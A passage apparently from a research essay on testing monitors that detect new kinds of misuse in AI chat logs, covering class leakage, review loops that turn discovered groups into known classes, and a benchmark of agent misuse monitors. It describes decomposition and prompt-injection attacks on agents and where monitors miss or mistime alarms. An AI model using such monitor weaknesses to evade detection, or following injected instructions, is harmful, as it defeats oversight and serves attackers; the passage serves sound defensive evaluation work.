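The embedding model was probably trained on thousands of articles about romance fraud, so it may place such conversations close together even if romance fraud is removed from April's logs. A misuse pattern that nobody has written about might not form such a neat group, so the test could make the method look better than it is. A model judge raises the same problem, because it was probably trained on similar articles.

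It is unclear how much it matters if a model has already seen the supposedly unseen classes in pretraining. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) notes that many methods for finding new classes of images start from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which contains some of those classes. In its own test on office objects, removing similar images from the pretraining data made little difference. There seems to be no comparable result for misuse logs. Feng and colleagues restricted their monitors' safety training but not the underlying models' pretraining.

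One solution is to hide a category that first appeared after the embedding model's training data ended, then repeat the test with a newer embedding model whose training data covers it. The newer model may be better overall, so the tester should check whether recall rises more for this category than for categories covered by both models' training data. Real new misuse is rarely new in every respect. People wrote about stalking long before chatbots could read photographs, so some of the advantage an embedding model gets from its training data would carry over to real use.

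Leakage can also make a method look worse than it is. Balachandran describes a test in which a detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the supposedly new class was still in the data that defined what was familiar. Removing that class and retraining the detector raised the AUROC to 0.911. In misuse logs, unlabelled romance fraud in April's "harmless" class would likewise make a detector look worse at finding romance fraud than it is.

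Balachandran suggests suspecting that examples of the hidden class have leaked when a classifier with labels separates that class almost perfectly but the best detector without labels has an AUROC below 0.65. On image data, this rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests. Nobody has checked the rule on chat logs, but a tester who saw this pattern should search the April data for leftover examples before blaming the method.

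Using the hidden labels to choose the number of components or the reading order would also leak information into the test. The tester can avoid this by choosing both settings on logs from earlier months, with different categories hidden.

### From reviewed cases to known classes

After finding one stalking request, a reviewer can read the other conversations for which the same component has a high responsibility and label those that match. With enough examples, stalking becomes a known class in the next fit, and the rejection class can then represent something else.

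Discovering a harmless class is just as useful. A reviewer who has read a few dozen video-editing requests can add video editing to the known classes. If the new class accounts for 99% of these requests, the rejection class shrinks to 500 video-editing requests and 100 stalking requests. The reviewer then needs to read only about 17 conversations, instead of 1,500, for a 95% chance of finding a stalking request.

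But a mistake at this stage can hide misuse from later reviewers. Ghantasala and colleagues warn that such a loop can reinforce its own errors if experts wrongly dismiss an alert. Their classifier had a class for alerts that an analyst would dismiss as routine. Seven days of real red-team activity reached the classifier, which put six in that class and rejected one.

Language models can help name the new groups. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a model proposed categories for illegal online promotions without being given a list, and found eight new ones, including usury and software piracy. Analysts would still have to check such categories. *LumiMAS* (2025), which uses a model to describe new failures of AI agents in free text, found that the model gave similar failures different names.

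*MOSLD-Bench* (Costache, Dragomir and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the loop with no human reviewers. The texts were mostly news articles, in 12 languages, with four known topics at first and new topics in each of three later windows. The system treated the 15% of texts that fitted the known topics worst as outliers, clustered them and retrained with the clusters as new classes. On the English data, its accuracy was 73%, 52% and 43% in the three windows, compared with 57%, 40% and 29% for a classifier that never learned the new topics.

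Learning new classes clearly helped, though accuracy fell as more topics arrived. The new topics made up about 43% of the first English window. Treating a fixed 15% of 10 million conversations as outliers would give 1.5 million outliers, at most 100 of them stalking requests. A test on misuse logs should likewise run for several months, to check whether the model recognises the stalking class in June and whether adding that class has made it less accurate on the older ones.

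### A benchmark for misuse monitors

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) proposes a common test for monitors of AI agents. The test contains about 6,200 artificial sessions with two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, an email or other tool result contains instructions that the agent then follows.

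The benchmark measures AUROC, recall at a false positive rate of at most 10%, and whether the first alarm falls within the "harm window", which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the action that carries out the attacker's goal. This timing is measured in messages within one session, so it is much finer than the time to detection described above, which is the number of days until anyone knows that a kind of misuse exists.

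When Gemma 4 26B, acting as the monitor, was told to judge the overall intent of the conversation, it achieved an AUROC of 0.96 on decomposition attacks but only 0.52 on prompt injection. When told to judge the agent's current action, it achieved 0.95 and 0.99 respectively. But on decomposition attacks, the best set-up raised its first alarm inside the harm window in only about half of the harmful sessions. In most of the others, the alarm came too early.

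Pramod and colleagues' main experiments don't leave out any category of misuse, so they don't measure detection of unseen categories. The poor result on prompt injection shows that instructions suited to one attack can fail on another, but prompt injection is well known and probably appears in Gemma's training data.

Someone could adapt the benchmark by leaving out one of the two attacks when fitting the known classes, then including it in the test data. That would give only two hidden categories. About half of the sessions are harmful, a single model wrote the agent's side of all of them, and they have no dates, so they can't be used to measure drift. Pramod and colleagues also expect their benchmark results to overestimate safety in real use, because nobody can list every harmful intention in advance.
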